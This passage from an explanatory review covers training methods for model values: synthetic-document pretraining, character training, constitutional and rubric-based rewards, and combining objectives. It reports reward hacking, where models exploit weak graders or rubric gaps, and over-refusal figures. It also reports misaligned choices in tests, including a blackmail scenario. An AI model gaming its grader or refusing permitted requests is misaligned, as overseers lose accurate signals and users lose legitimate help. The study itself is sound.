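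In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) introduced the material even earlier. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text. For one version, they added 5 billion tokens of synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well when the stakes are high. They then had each model choose between an aligned and a misaligned action. Adding the documents reduced the share of misaligned choices from 45% to 9%, and from 40% to 6% on questions about scenarios the documents had not been written to cover. After both versions had the same later training, the figures were 34% without the documents and 9% with them. Average scores on seven tests of ability dropped by at most four percentage points. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of training gave most of the benefit, so a developer does not need to restart training from scratch.

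In their experiments, training on documents about badly behaved AI systems at first raised the rate of misaligned choices to 51%, but after later training that model made fewer misaligned choices than the one with no added documents. Some of the benefit may therefore come from reading about such situations, whether the AI in them behaves well or badly. The models were also choosing between two written options, which is much easier than acting well in a long task.

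*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this kind of training works under less favourable conditions. The researchers invented a charter for assigning crews to trading voyages, which ignores price, and trained a 110-billion-parameter model on 190 million tokens about it. They then fine-tuned the model on 8,192 decisions in which the crew required by the charter was also the cheapest. In later decisions where the required crew was not the cheapest, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning but replaced 164 of the decisions (2%) with ones that favoured the cheapest crew over the charter. This time, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, it still recalled the charter and endorsed it about as strongly as before.

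The researchers also fine-tuned models on examples of five of the charter's seven clauses. The largest model followed the other two clauses 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had not been trained on documents about the charter. For a smaller model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gains were smaller when the documents described those two clauses but gave no examples of anyone following them.

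OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* supports the same conclusion. According to Baines and colleagues, it found that the effects tended to fade as models learned to reason, with no clear improvement on more realistic tests. Baines and colleagues used one artificial setting for their main experiments and mostly ran each version once, and they expect that leading developers have better methods. Their results don't contradict Anthropic's, because Anthropic followed its documents with training that supported the same values. For the library, these results suggest that documents can supplement examples but not replace them, and that a few hundred old chat logs in which staff recommend whatever is popular could undo much of what the documents taught.

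### Training a character

Companies also train their assistants to have a consistent character, but they had published few details of how they do it when *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) provided a complete method with code and data. The method starts with about ten first-person statements. The library's list might include "I treat every question as a fair one, and I show people how to check what I tell them."

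A larger model receives the written statements of values and answers a set of prompts in character. The model in training answers the same prompts without the statements, then learns to prefer the larger model's answers to its own. After that, the model in training writes 10,000 reflections on its own character, such as a biography of itself, and holds 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. It then trains on all 12,000 texts.

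The researchers gave three small open models 11 characters each, including loving, sarcastic and sycophantic ones. To test how robust each character was, they began a conversation with an answer from the original model, had the trained model continue it, and used a classifier to identify the character. The classifier scored between 0.86 and 0.95 out of 1 after the full method, and between 0.66 and 0.84 without the self-written texts.

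Maiya and colleagues say that this training changes manner more than content. When they asked five versions of one model where to buy steroids, for instance, all five declined, each in its own voice. Yet when they trained the Qwen model to be a candid assistant that "tells hard truths", its score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell from 54.7% to 47.9%. With the same character, the Llama model's score also fell, while Gemma's rose slightly. An organisation whose stated value is honesty would need to check the facts in the answers as well as the voice.

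### What Anthropic and OpenAI publish

In January 2026 Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a new constitution written mainly for Claude to read. Anthropic treats it as the final authority on the model's character and wants all other training to be consistent with it. The document gives reasons for its guidance, which Anthropic believes makes training more likely to produce good values. Kutasov and colleagues' results support that belief, and the company has used their methods in every Claude model since Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 never misbehaved in the blackmail test or similar ones, though the researchers warn that other scenarios might still expose a fault.

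OpenAI writes its Model Spec mainly for people, so that staff and outsiders can argue about how its models should behave. The Spec usually describes behaviour that OpenAI expects its models to reach within about three months. OpenAI says its models still depart from the Spec because training lags behind changes to the text, can't cover every situation, and sometimes teaches the wrong thing by accident. A model can also give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. OpenAI says deliberative alignment helps with this but doesn't solve it.

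Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, measured how closely OpenAI's models follow its Model Spec, using 596 prompts that cover all its policies on text. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. Part of the improvement arose because OpenAI changed the Spec after training the older models. The prompts are also mostly simple, everyday requests, so the scores are weak evidence of how the models handle conflicting or adversarial ones. OpenAI used a different method in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026), rewarding beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. The gains extended beyond the subjects used in training and persisted under adversarial pressure.

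### How a dataset goes wrong

Each common fault in a values-targeted dataset leaves a recognisable pattern in the model's answers.

| Fault | How it shows | In the library's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Only easy cases | Ordinary requests go well, but answers change when values conflict | It handles gardening books perfectly and hands over the herbal ones without a warning |
| A learned tone without the substance | Answers sound right but lack the facts or actions the value requires | It opens with "no judgement here" and leaves a false claim uncorrected |
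| Annotators read the value differently | Reviewers split over the same kind of prompt, and similar questions get inconsistent answers | It corrects a false claim about herbs but not one about vaccines |
| A single format | The model behaves well in chat and badly with tools | It won't discuss a neighbour's loans but will email a list of them |
| Examples too close to the test | The test score rises and broader measures don't | It refuses to discuss divorce books but reveals who borrowed a book on debt |
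| Contradictory examples elsewhere in training | The model can recite the value but doesn't act on it | It explains the privacy rule correctly and then breaks it |

Easy cases are a problem because a model can get them right for the wrong reason. Decisions in which the charter and the lowest price agreed could teach a model to save money just as well as they could teach it to follow the charter. When Baines and colleagues gave these decisions to a model that had read documents about maximising profit instead, it later chose the cheapest crew in 92% of the cases where the two conflicted. The library should therefore put most of its effort into prompts that a merely agreeable assistant and a faithful one would answer differently.

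Reviewers can catch a tone the model has learned by rewriting each answer in neutral prose before judging it. The good answer about insulin would lose almost nothing, while the bad one would be left with only an offer of three books and advice to ask a professional.

Finding disagreements between annotators takes the least work before the dataset exists. Two staff members can independently answer the same ten conflicting prompts. If one thinks that "never judge" rules out mentioning the medical evidence and the other doesn't, more examples will only teach the model both readings. The staff need to settle the question in the behaviour description first, then rewrite the answers to match.

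## Scoring answers against the written values

A dataset of model answers covers only the situations its writers thought to include. During reinforcement learning, a model keeps producing new answers, and each one needs a score. Developers can give the written values to a second model, called a grader, which scores each answer against them. The written values then become part of the training objective, so rewording them can change what training rewards.

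### Constitutional AI

Anthropic developed the best-known early version of this method in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). The researchers wanted to fix an assistant that dodged sensitive questions because raters had rewarded evasiveness, and they wanted an objective that outsiders could read. They kept human judgements of helpfulness but replaced human judgements of harmlessness with short written principles.

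In the first stage, a model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt designed to provoke a harmful answer, such as a request to hack into a neighbour's wifi. A program picks one of 16 principles at random and instructs the model to criticise its answer using that principle, then rewrite it. After four rounds, the researchers fine-tune a fresh model on the rewritten answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones. The first rewrite usually removed most of the harm. The criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, and large models did almost as well without them.

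In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each prompt. A grader reads both answers and a principle, such as choosing what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". It then gives each answer a probability of being the better one, and these probabilities become the label. Bai and colleagues trained a reward model on 182,831 such comparisons and 135,296 human judgements of helpfulness, then used it for reinforcement learning.

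The resulting 52-billion-parameter model was less harmful at a given level of helpfulness than models trained on human judgements alone, and it was almost never evasive. But the people comparing the models had instructions to mark down evasive answers, while the people who supplied the older training labels had no such instructions. Some of the improvement may therefore come from clearer instructions rather than from replacing people with a model.

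Over-optimisation appeared here too. Models trained for too long became harsh, or added stock reassurance to most of their replies to hostile prompts. When a user asked whether white people are superior, one model called the user "valued and worthy". Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help.

### Rule-based rewards

A grader told to choose the less harmful answer has to decide what counts as harm. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI gave the grader much less discretion in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*. They broke a policy on unsafe requests into propositions, which are true-or-false statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user's request". They had noticed that language models judge narrow statements like these more accurately than they rate an answer against a whole policy.

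Rules then rank the combinations. If the model should refuse a request, the ideal answer apologises briefly and declines without judging the user. A judgemental refusal ranks lower, and an answer that complies ranks lowest. The grader estimates the probability *φ* that each proposition is true, and a weighted sum of these probabilities is added to the ordinary reward for helpfulness:

total reward = helpfulness reward + *w*₁*φ*₁ + *w*₂*φ*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*φ*ₙ

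The researchers fitted the weights to examples. For each of about 6,700 prompts, a language model wrote four answers whose correct ranking was known from the rules. For every pair of differently ranked answers, fitting reduces this loss:

loss = max(0, 1 + total reward of the worse answer − total reward of the better answer)

Suppose the helpfulness reward is 0.2 for a clean refusal and 0.5 for a judgemental one, which gives a loss of 1.3. A weight of −1.5 on "criticises the user's request" lowers the judgemental refusal's score to −1.0, so the clean one scores 1.2 higher and the loss is zero. Each type of response has only about 20 weights, which a laptop can fit in minutes. When the policy changes, the team can edit the rules and refit the weights without collecting thousands of new labels.

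Human evaluators on the research team, who didn't know which model had written which answer, produced these results:

| Training | Answers free of unsafe content | Safe requests not refused | Combined score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8% |
| With human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7% |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1% |

The human labels made the model safe but overcautious. An early version refused every safe request in the researchers' test, because the labelled data contained too few examples of such refusals being rated badly. Rule-based rewards avoided most of this overcaution, although the model trained with them had a combined score only slightly better than that of the model with no safety training. They also depended on a capable grader, as the largest one judged 94% of the propositions correctly and the smallest 44%.

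### Rubric rewards

The same few propositions can describe a good refusal of almost anything, but a good answer about chest pain has little in common with one about a rash. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, therefore gave each training prompt its own rubric. They used about 40,000 prompts in medicine and science, and language models wrote 7 to 20 items for each one, working from a reference answer. The grader marks each item as met or not met, and the formula is:

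score = total weight of the items met / total weight of all items

Essential items had a weight of 1, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3, and avoiding a known pitfall earned 0.9. In another version, the grader read the rubric and gave a single rating from 1 to 10. This version scored best overall, but the weighted formula makes it easier to see why an answer got its score.

Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in several ways and tested it on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors.

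| How the grader scored answers in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Overall rating, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Overall rating, compared with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A good reference answer seems to matter more than whether a person or a model writes a rubric from it. In a separate comparison, a fixed list of general items, such as "response is concise", did worse than rubrics written for each prompt. So an organisation that wants honest answers probably can't just add "is honest" to every rubric.

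Rubrics can also work alongside automatic checks. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes an experiment that used exact checks for problems with one right answer and rubrics for open-ended questions. The combination did better than either alone.

### A rubric for a shop's promise

Suppose an invented computer shop promises, "We tell customers when a cheaper product would do." A customer asks its chat assistant about the £1,400 Pro laptop, which they want for email, video calls and household accounts. The shop also sells a £450 laptop that does all of this well. In training, the model produces two answers. Answer A is:

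> The £450 laptop will do everything you've described, so I'd buy that one and keep the other £950. If you still prefer the Pro, I can reserve it for you.

Answer B is:

> Good choice! The Pro is our fastest laptop, so it will fly through your email, calls and accounts. Would you like me to reserve one?

The staff have written five items for this prompt:

| Item | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
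| Names a cheaper product that the shop sells | 3 | Met | Not met |
| Gives the difference in price | 2 | Met | Not met |
| Explains what the customer would give up by paying less | 2 | Not met | Not met |
| Relates the advice to the customer's intended use | 2 | Met | Met |
| Is polite and leaves the decision to the customer | 1 | Met | Met |
| **Score** | **10** | **0.8** | **0.3** |

The rubric ranks these two correctly. But reinforcement learning keeps producing new answers, and one of them might be Answer C:

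> We also have a laptop for £450, which is £950 less, but it has a slower processor and a duller screen. People who buy it for email, video calls and accounts often regret it. It's up to you.

This answer meets all five items and scores 1.0, so training would favour it over Answer A. But it discourages the customer from buying the cheaper laptop, which would meet their needs. The staff had assumed that if an assistant mentions a cheaper product, it is recommending it.

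To repair the rubric, they could change the first item to "says plainly that the cheaper product is good enough for these uses". They could also add a fault with a weight of −5: "gives a reason to spend more that doesn't hold for these uses". Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula that handles negative weights by awarding points for each fault an answer avoids:

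score = (weight of desired items met + weight of faults avoided) / total weight

All weights count as positive in this formula, so the total is now 15. Answer A scores 13/15, or 0.87, while Answer C falls to 0.47 and Answer B to 0.20.

The grader can't apply the new items without each laptop's specifications, so the shop should include these in the grader's prompt. The training prompts also need some customers who edit films and need the Pro, with rubrics that penalise recommending the cheaper laptop to them. Otherwise the model could earn full marks by recommending the cheapest product to everyone.

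### General principles or specific rules

A developer could write thousands of such items or a single sentence. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested how much one general idea could achieve. They trained one reward model with principles aimed at five worrying traits, including a stated desire for power, and another with nine versions of the idea that an AI should do what is best for humanity. Both models then scored pairs of harmless and risky answers to questions about these and related traits.

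With 175 billion parameters, the general version did nearly as well as the specific one on some traits. It did worst on AI systems insisting on their own identity, where it preferred the harmless answer only about 60% of the time, perhaps because the link to humanity's good is less obvious. In smaller models, the general principles were mostly ineffective at detecting these traits. The researchers also trained a chatbot with the general principles and human judgements of helpfulness. It was almost as harmless as one trained with an ordinary constitution, and it expressed less desire for power. Without the helpfulness judgements, the chatbot became evasive after about 250 training steps.

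Today's models are far more capable, so size may no longer be the main obstacle. But Kundu and colleagues point out that the developer leaves the model to interpret "best for humanity", a problem that a better model doesn't remove. The interpretation comes from the model's training text in ways nobody can easily trace, and it may vary with language and culture.

At the other extreme, Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, wrote very long definitions of single categories for Cisco. Their definition of harassment runs to over 300 lines, with decision steps, exceptions and worked examples. They had models from several companies classify real ChatGPT conversations using either a one-paragraph definition or the full document. With the paragraph, pairs of models disagreed on between 2 and 66 conversations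 in every 1,000. With the full document, the leading models disagreed on fewer than 3 in every 1,000, and the largest improvement was 57-fold.

Long rules also suited models better than people. When three people used the full document to label conversations for non-violent crime, they did not all agree on 301 in every 1,000, compared with 84 for three models. The people tended to react to alarming words without working through the decision steps. A small model, GPT-5.4 Nano, was much less consistent than the larger ones, so detailed rules don't remove the need for a capable grader. Even perfect agreement among graders doesn't show that the rule they are applying is a good one.

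Anthropic's 2026 constitution, as quoted in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), describes rules as predictable and easy to evaluate but says they "fail to anticipate every situation". Judgement can adapt to new cases, and most organisations will need both rules and judgement. The computer shop could have a strict rule against revealing what other customers bought, because the right answer rarely varies. Whether a laptop "would do" depends on the customer, so a principle with an explanation and several examples is likely to work better for that question.

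### When the text is ambiguous or contradicts itself

Some principles in a long specification will conflict. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for such conflicts systematically in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They took pairs from a list of 3,307 values and had language models write requests that set one value against the other. For example, one user wants a paragraph promising the board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats.

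Twelve leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. Another model scored how strongly each answer favoured each value, from 0 to 6. At least two models disagreed significantly in over 220,000 of the more than 300,000 scenarios, and most models diverged substantially in over 70,000.

The researchers then checked whether this disagreement pointed to faults in the text. Five of the models came from OpenAI, so three graders decided by majority vote whether their answers complied with OpenAI's Model Spec. All five models failed in 9.7% of the scenarios where they disagreed most, compared with 0.7% of those where they largely agreed. If five quite different answers all fail, there may be no answer that satisfies the Spec.

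Some of these failures involved contradictions in the Spec. It tells models to assume that users have good intentions, but it also restricts dangerous information. If a request could serve either research or harm, and the Spec doesn't mention that risk, either helping or refusing breaks a principle. In other scenarios the text was too loose. When a user asked how to build weapons for self-defence, every model refused to explain how to make a gun. Some also suggested safer ways to stay protected, but the graders judged all the answers equally compliant. A reward based on compliance alone wouldn't teach a model to give the more helpful refusal.

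The graders often disagreed too. Across 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged a problem in 48%, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged one in about 36%. Pairs of graders agreed between 68% and 77% of the time. Fleiss' kappa for the three was 0.42, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In one case, a parent wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. o3 passed an answer that provided one, on the grounds that everything in it was true. Claude 4 Sonnet failed the same answer, counting the omission of established science as inaccurate.

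These rates suggest that on hard cases, the reward depends partly on which grader the developer chooses. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) supports this, finding that a different method of interpretation can substantially change a model's behaviour even when the rule and the case stay the same. Zhang and colleagues designed their scenarios to be difficult, so the rates don't describe everyday requests.

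A developer can use these disagreements to improve the wording before training. Berlin and Swanda run several companies' models on the same conversations, since models from one family tend to share biases. When the models disagree, an AI system finds the passage that caused the disagreement and drafts a correction, which a person accepts, changes or rejects. They then repeat the test to make sure the new wording hasn't caused problems elsewhere. The computer shop could test the phrase "would do" in the same way. If graders disagree about whether a laptop that will be too slow in two years "would do", the staff need to decide how long a purchase should last.

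### How models exploit graders and rubrics

A grader's score against a rubric is still a proxy for the value, even when the written value is clear. Wang and colleagues point out in their survey of reward hacking that a model trained on another model's judgements can learn to exploit that model's blind spots.

To measure how much this matters, Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. At regular intervals, they took the rubric items that the training grader had just begun to mark as met and had three leading models from different companies judge them. The table gives the share that all three rejected.

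| Training grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak grader, most of the apparent progress late in training was therefore false. The weak grader made three kinds of error about equally often: it accepted answers that met only part of an item, gave credit for things the answer only implied, or accepted a related point in place of the required one. The stronger grader made these errors about a seventh as often. Larger Qwen models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited the weak grader just as much.

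Given these results, some of the earlier improvement on HealthBench in *Rubrics as Rewards* may have come from answers that the grader overrates, because Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini both to train their models and to score them. Their best method also scored up to 7% higher on a multiple-choice science test than rating without a rubric. That gain is smaller but harder to attribute to the grader, because the test has right answers.

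A more accurate grader can't fix a rubric that leaves something out. In the medical experiment with the strong grader, the panel preferred the trained model to the original on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics. Without them, it preferred the original on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

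This is probably because about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 9% depended on being correct or avoiding a fault. It is easy to list the facts a good answer should mention but hard to list every way an answer could mislead. The model learned to write longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. Answer C in the computer shop example did well for a similar reason. Four of the five rubric items rewarded saying something, and none penalised bad advice.

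Mahmoud and colleagues did not test this explanation by changing the rubrics, and ran each version only once. The panel also consisted of models, which may share preferences of their own. Still, the disagreement is hard to dismiss, because the same judges reversed their verdict when the rubric was removed.

### Better graders, fresher rubrics and human checks

Using a stronger grader is the most direct improvement. It cut the loss of overall quality by more than half in medicine and by about four fifths in science, but did not eliminate it. Developers often use weaker graders because a training run may need millions of judgements, and weaker graders are much cheaper to run.

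Developers can also improve the rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a method that repairs faults in rubrics before training starts. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random selection of items at each training step, so that the rubric keeps changing. This should make it harder to tailor answers to particular items, but it can't add an item that nobody wrote. To find missing items, Mahmoud and colleagues point to methods that update the rubric during training by comparing pairs of answers. If the computer shop's staff had compared Answer A with Answer C as soon as the model began producing Answer C, they would have seen which item was missing.

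Another option is to stop training before the model starts exploiting the grader. The training score can't show when to stop, because with the weak grader it kept rising to the end. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that doesn't need a second grader. They collected the model's answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compared how probable those answers were with and without the rubric. The two probabilities move closer together as the model absorbs the rubric. This measure had correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's scores and peaked within 100 training steps of them. It can show when a model has stopped learning from a rubric, but it doesn't test whether the rubric was right.

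Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a setting for testing such warning signs. They gave a grader known biases so that they could tell when a model started to exploit those biases and whether a detector flagged it.

People still need to check the grader and the rubric, though they don't have to score every answer. Mu and colleagues labelled 518 answers by hand and used them to correct their grader's prompts. To check a rubric, people should compare answers from before and after training without seeing the rubric, as the panel did, and concentrate on the highest-scoring answers. The computer shop's staff could read twenty of these a week and note which laptop they would buy after each one. They would soon notice answer C, because they would keep choosing the Pro after reading it.

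## Combining several values: weights, limits and adjustment after training

The computer shop's rubric combined several values, such as politeness and honesty about cheaper products, into one weighted score. Most systems have to serve more than one value, and how the developer combines them determines which one takes priority when they conflict. The table compares three common methods.

| Method | What people choose | What it assumes | How failure shows |
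|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | A weight for each measure | A gain on one measure can make up for any loss on another, at a fixed rate | The total rises while one measure collapses |
| Minimum levels | One measure to maximise, and a level that each of the others must reach | One model can reach all the levels, and the measures are still reliable there | Training never reaches a level, or reaches it on average and fails badly in some cases |
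| Adjustment after training | The cost of each kind of error, applied to a finished model's output | The output is accurate and contains the information the decision needs | Decisions stay poor whatever costs people enter |

### When a weighted sum gives a value away

The formula for a weighted sum is:

total = *w*₁ × measure 1 + *w*₂ × measure 2 + … + *w*ₙ × measure *n*

Social media feeds rank posts this way, and *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) calls it the dominant practical workaround when developers train a language model on several rewards.

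Suppose a housing charity has promised "quick answers that tenants can rely on". Its engineers have built three versions of a chat assistant. Questions that the assistant can't resolve go to a phone line.

| Version | Questions resolved in the chat | Eviction answers that are correct | Total with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 96% | 78.0 |
| B | 72% | 86% | 79.0 |
| C | 95% | 70% | 82.5 |

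With equal weights, the charity would launch version C, which answers three in ten of tenants' eviction questions wrongly. If it instead required at least 85% of eviction answers to be correct and then chose the version that resolves the most questions, it would launch version B.

The engineers could not get the same result by changing the weights, because no weights give B the highest total. A has the highest total when resolving questions has less than about 43% of the weight, and C does when it has more. A tiny change in the weights around that point therefore switches the charity from its most cautious assistant to its most careless one. This happens because B falls slightly below the straight line between A and C on a graph of the two measures, and an option below such a line never has the highest weighted sum.

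The effect of a weight also depends on the units of the scores. If one reward model gives scores from 0 to 1 and another from −10 to 10, equal weights give the second about twenty times the influence. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* lists two faults of the method: this sensitivity to scale, and rewards that push the model's parameters in opposite directions. Leaving a value out is the same as giving it a weight of zero, which is the case covered by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about omitted attributes.

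### Training with minimum levels

With minimum levels, the developer's problem is:

maximise the main measure, subject to measure *i* ≥ minimum *i* for every other measure

*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes this as a widely studied way to align language models. Training usually turns the problem into a sum whose weights change:

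main measure + *μ*₁ × (measure 1 − minimum 1) + *μ*₂ × (measure 2 − minimum 2) + …

Each *μ* is a Lagrange multiplier, a weight that can't fall below zero. The training program raises it while the measure is below its minimum and lowers it while the measure is above it. People can therefore choose minimums they understand, such as 85% correct, and the program searches for the weights.

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, used this method to make a small chatbot, Alpaca-7B, both helpful and harmless. Crowdworkers judged the two qualities separately, so they could rank an answer explaining how to become a serial killer as both more helpful and more harmful than a refusal. They agreed with one another 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall judgement. The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and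 a cost model on the harmlessness judgements. They then trained the chatbot to maximise reward while keeping the average cost within a limit, which works like a minimum level of harmlessness.

After three rounds, the share of harmful answers to the test prompts had fallen from 53% to 2.5%, and people also found the answers more helpful. The limit wasn't the only cause, because the researchers had also added new adversarial prompts after the first round. To isolate the limit's effect better, they trained seven more versions with fixed weights on harm, from 0.01 to 100. The lowest and highest weights improved one quality but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but still improved the model less than the limit did. GPT-4 judged this comparison, and a weight the researchers didn't try might have done better.

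Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to be harmless, but reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so they limited the average harmfulness of answers instead. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds that Dai and colleagues' method gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet even that limit.

An average can hide unreliable advice to some tenants. The housing charity could send 42% of its chats to version C and the rest to version A. It would resolve 75% of questions, more than with version B, and 85% of its eviction answers would be correct. But whether a tenant got reliable advice would depend on which version they were sent to. If the promise applies to each tenant, the charity also needs a minimum for each version it uses, and perhaps for each group of tenants.

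The way developers combine the terms can also undermine the limits. Group Relative Policy Optimization, a popular training method, scores several answers to the same prompt and divides the scores by how much they vary. Girgis and de Schaetzen (2026) show in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* that if developers add the reward and the penalties together before this step, changing one multiplier also changes the influence of every other term. For example, if a reward and one penalty vary independently and by the same amount, raising the penalty's multiplier from 1 to 3 cuts the effective weight on the reward from 0.71 to 0.32. Their corrected method kept to its limits better in driving and mathematics tasks without performing worse.

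Developers can also rank values in a strict order. *CONCUR* (2026) lists this approach, called lexicographic, among the alternatives. A strict order suits a value that nothing should outweigh. Taken literally, though, it lets a tiny gain on the first value justify any loss on the second.

### When a measure also needs a ceiling

A minimum level protects a value only if the measure still tracks the value at that level. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when it doesn't. The researchers trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely its reply matched the wording of a reference reply, and the other measured whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question. Their held-out measure averaged other scores for the quality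 and variety of the text.

Training on either reward alone first raised the held-out measure and then lowered it. The reward level at which the measure began to fall is called a proxy point. Because the two rewards were correlated, the best combination of reward levels differed from the two proxy points found separately, and worked better as targets.

The researchers then trained the model to stay as close as possible to the original while bringing each reward up to its proxy point and holding it there. This method got a better held-out score than a fixed weighted sum given the same number of tuning runs, and it was more stable when they trained for three times as long. Setting the targets 10% too low made the held-out score level off early, and setting them 10% too high caused over-optimisation. A version that treated the proxy points only as minimums scored slightly lower, perhaps because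 the intent score kept rising past its useful range.

The experiment used only two rewards and a very weak model. The method also requires occasional access to a better, held-out measure, because a team can't tell from the proxies alone where they stop being useful. A team that has such a measure should check it before raising the minimum for a proxy, because requiring a high score on a poor proxy can make the system worse.

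### Many requirements, each with its own limit

A developer can rarely reduce an intention to two or three measures. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, propose describing it with a large family of proxies. Each proxy consists of a loss function, a range of situations in which to measure the loss, and an acceptable loss. The objective is to minimise:

the probability that a proxy drawn at random from the family has an average loss above its acceptable loss

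Their main example is a self-driving car that learns by imitating people. Model A predicts ordinary driving slightly better than model B but responds much worse to rare hazards. Suppose A's loss is 0.01 lower than B's in ordinary driving and 50 higher in a hazard, and one example in 10,000 contains a hazard. A's average loss is still about 0.005 lower, so a developer who looked only at the average would choose the more dangerous model.

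With a family of proxies, the developer sets separate requirements for ordinary driving and hazards. Once the model imitates ordinary driving well enough, further improvement there gets no credit, so it can't offset a failure in hazards. The developer also measures the hazard requirement only in hazardous situations, so those situations count fully even though they are rare.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua adapt a technique called boosting to train for many requirements at once. The developer trains a model on a weighted average of the losses, tests it on fresh examples, increases the weights on the requirements it is furthest from meeting, and trains another. The final system picks one of these models at random each time it is used. They prove that the system's average loss can meet every requirement used in training, although individual models may not. The proof assumes that some single model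 can meet all the requirements by a margin, and that each round produces a model close to the best one for its weights.

The developer also keeps some requirements out of training and tests whether the finished model meets them. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua calculate how many tests are enough. If losses range from 0 to 1, the developer can draw 120 new requirements at random and test each on 35 examples. A model that misses more than 5% of all requirements in the family by more than 0.1 then has at most a 5% chance of passing all 120 tests. The developer must choose the model before drawing the requirements, and needs a new set after using the results to change the model.

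These theorems apply only to the family of requirements that somebody has chosen. A thousand near-copies of one requirement would cover very little of what people want. The share of the family devoted to each kind of requirement also works as a weight, so somebody still has to decide what matters most. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI agent could write the requirements, but warn that it might share blind spots with the model in training. They also leave open how many training requirements a model needs before it will meet new ones.

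### Why weighting errors in training can backfire

When a model predicts probabilities, people can apply their values to its output instead of including them in training. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) compared this with the usual practice of putting the values in the loss. Their main example is a model that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, where a missed case can be fatal and a false alarm inconveniences the patient. If doctors consider a missed case 99 times as bad as a false alarm, engineers often multiply the loss on pneumonia cases by 99.

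The researchers used a public collection of X-rays and kept the 91,324 images with a single label. They trained the same neural network five times with the 99:1 weights and five times without, then adjusted the unweighted models' predictions to reflect the weights. They judged both groups by the weighted loss on new images. Training without weights and adjusting afterwards gave a loss 6.96% lower on average, even though the other models had been trained on that loss. The adjusted models had a lower loss in every run and after every pass through the training data.

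They repeated the comparison with other diseases and with ordinary photographs, giving one class 99 times the weight of the others. In one test, they instead gave rarer diseases more weight. The last column of the table shows the gain in a score that counts correct final decisions, weighted in the same way.

| What the weights emphasised | Reduction in weighted loss | Gain in final decisions |
|---|---|---|
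| Pneumonia | 6.96% | 5.82% |
| Enlarged heart (cardiomegaly) | 4.49% | 0.00% |
| Infiltration in the lungs | 1.40% | 0.00% |
| Collapsed lung (pneumothorax) | 6.22% | 2.25% |
| Rarer diseases | 3.73% | 4.00% |
| Photographs of cats | 27.3% | 0.10% |
| Photographs of maple trees | 15.4% | 0.94% |

Adjusting predictions after training gave a lower weighted loss on average in every application. The adjustment was essential, because without it the unweighted pneumonia model did worse than the weighted one.

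For two outcomes, the adjustment is:

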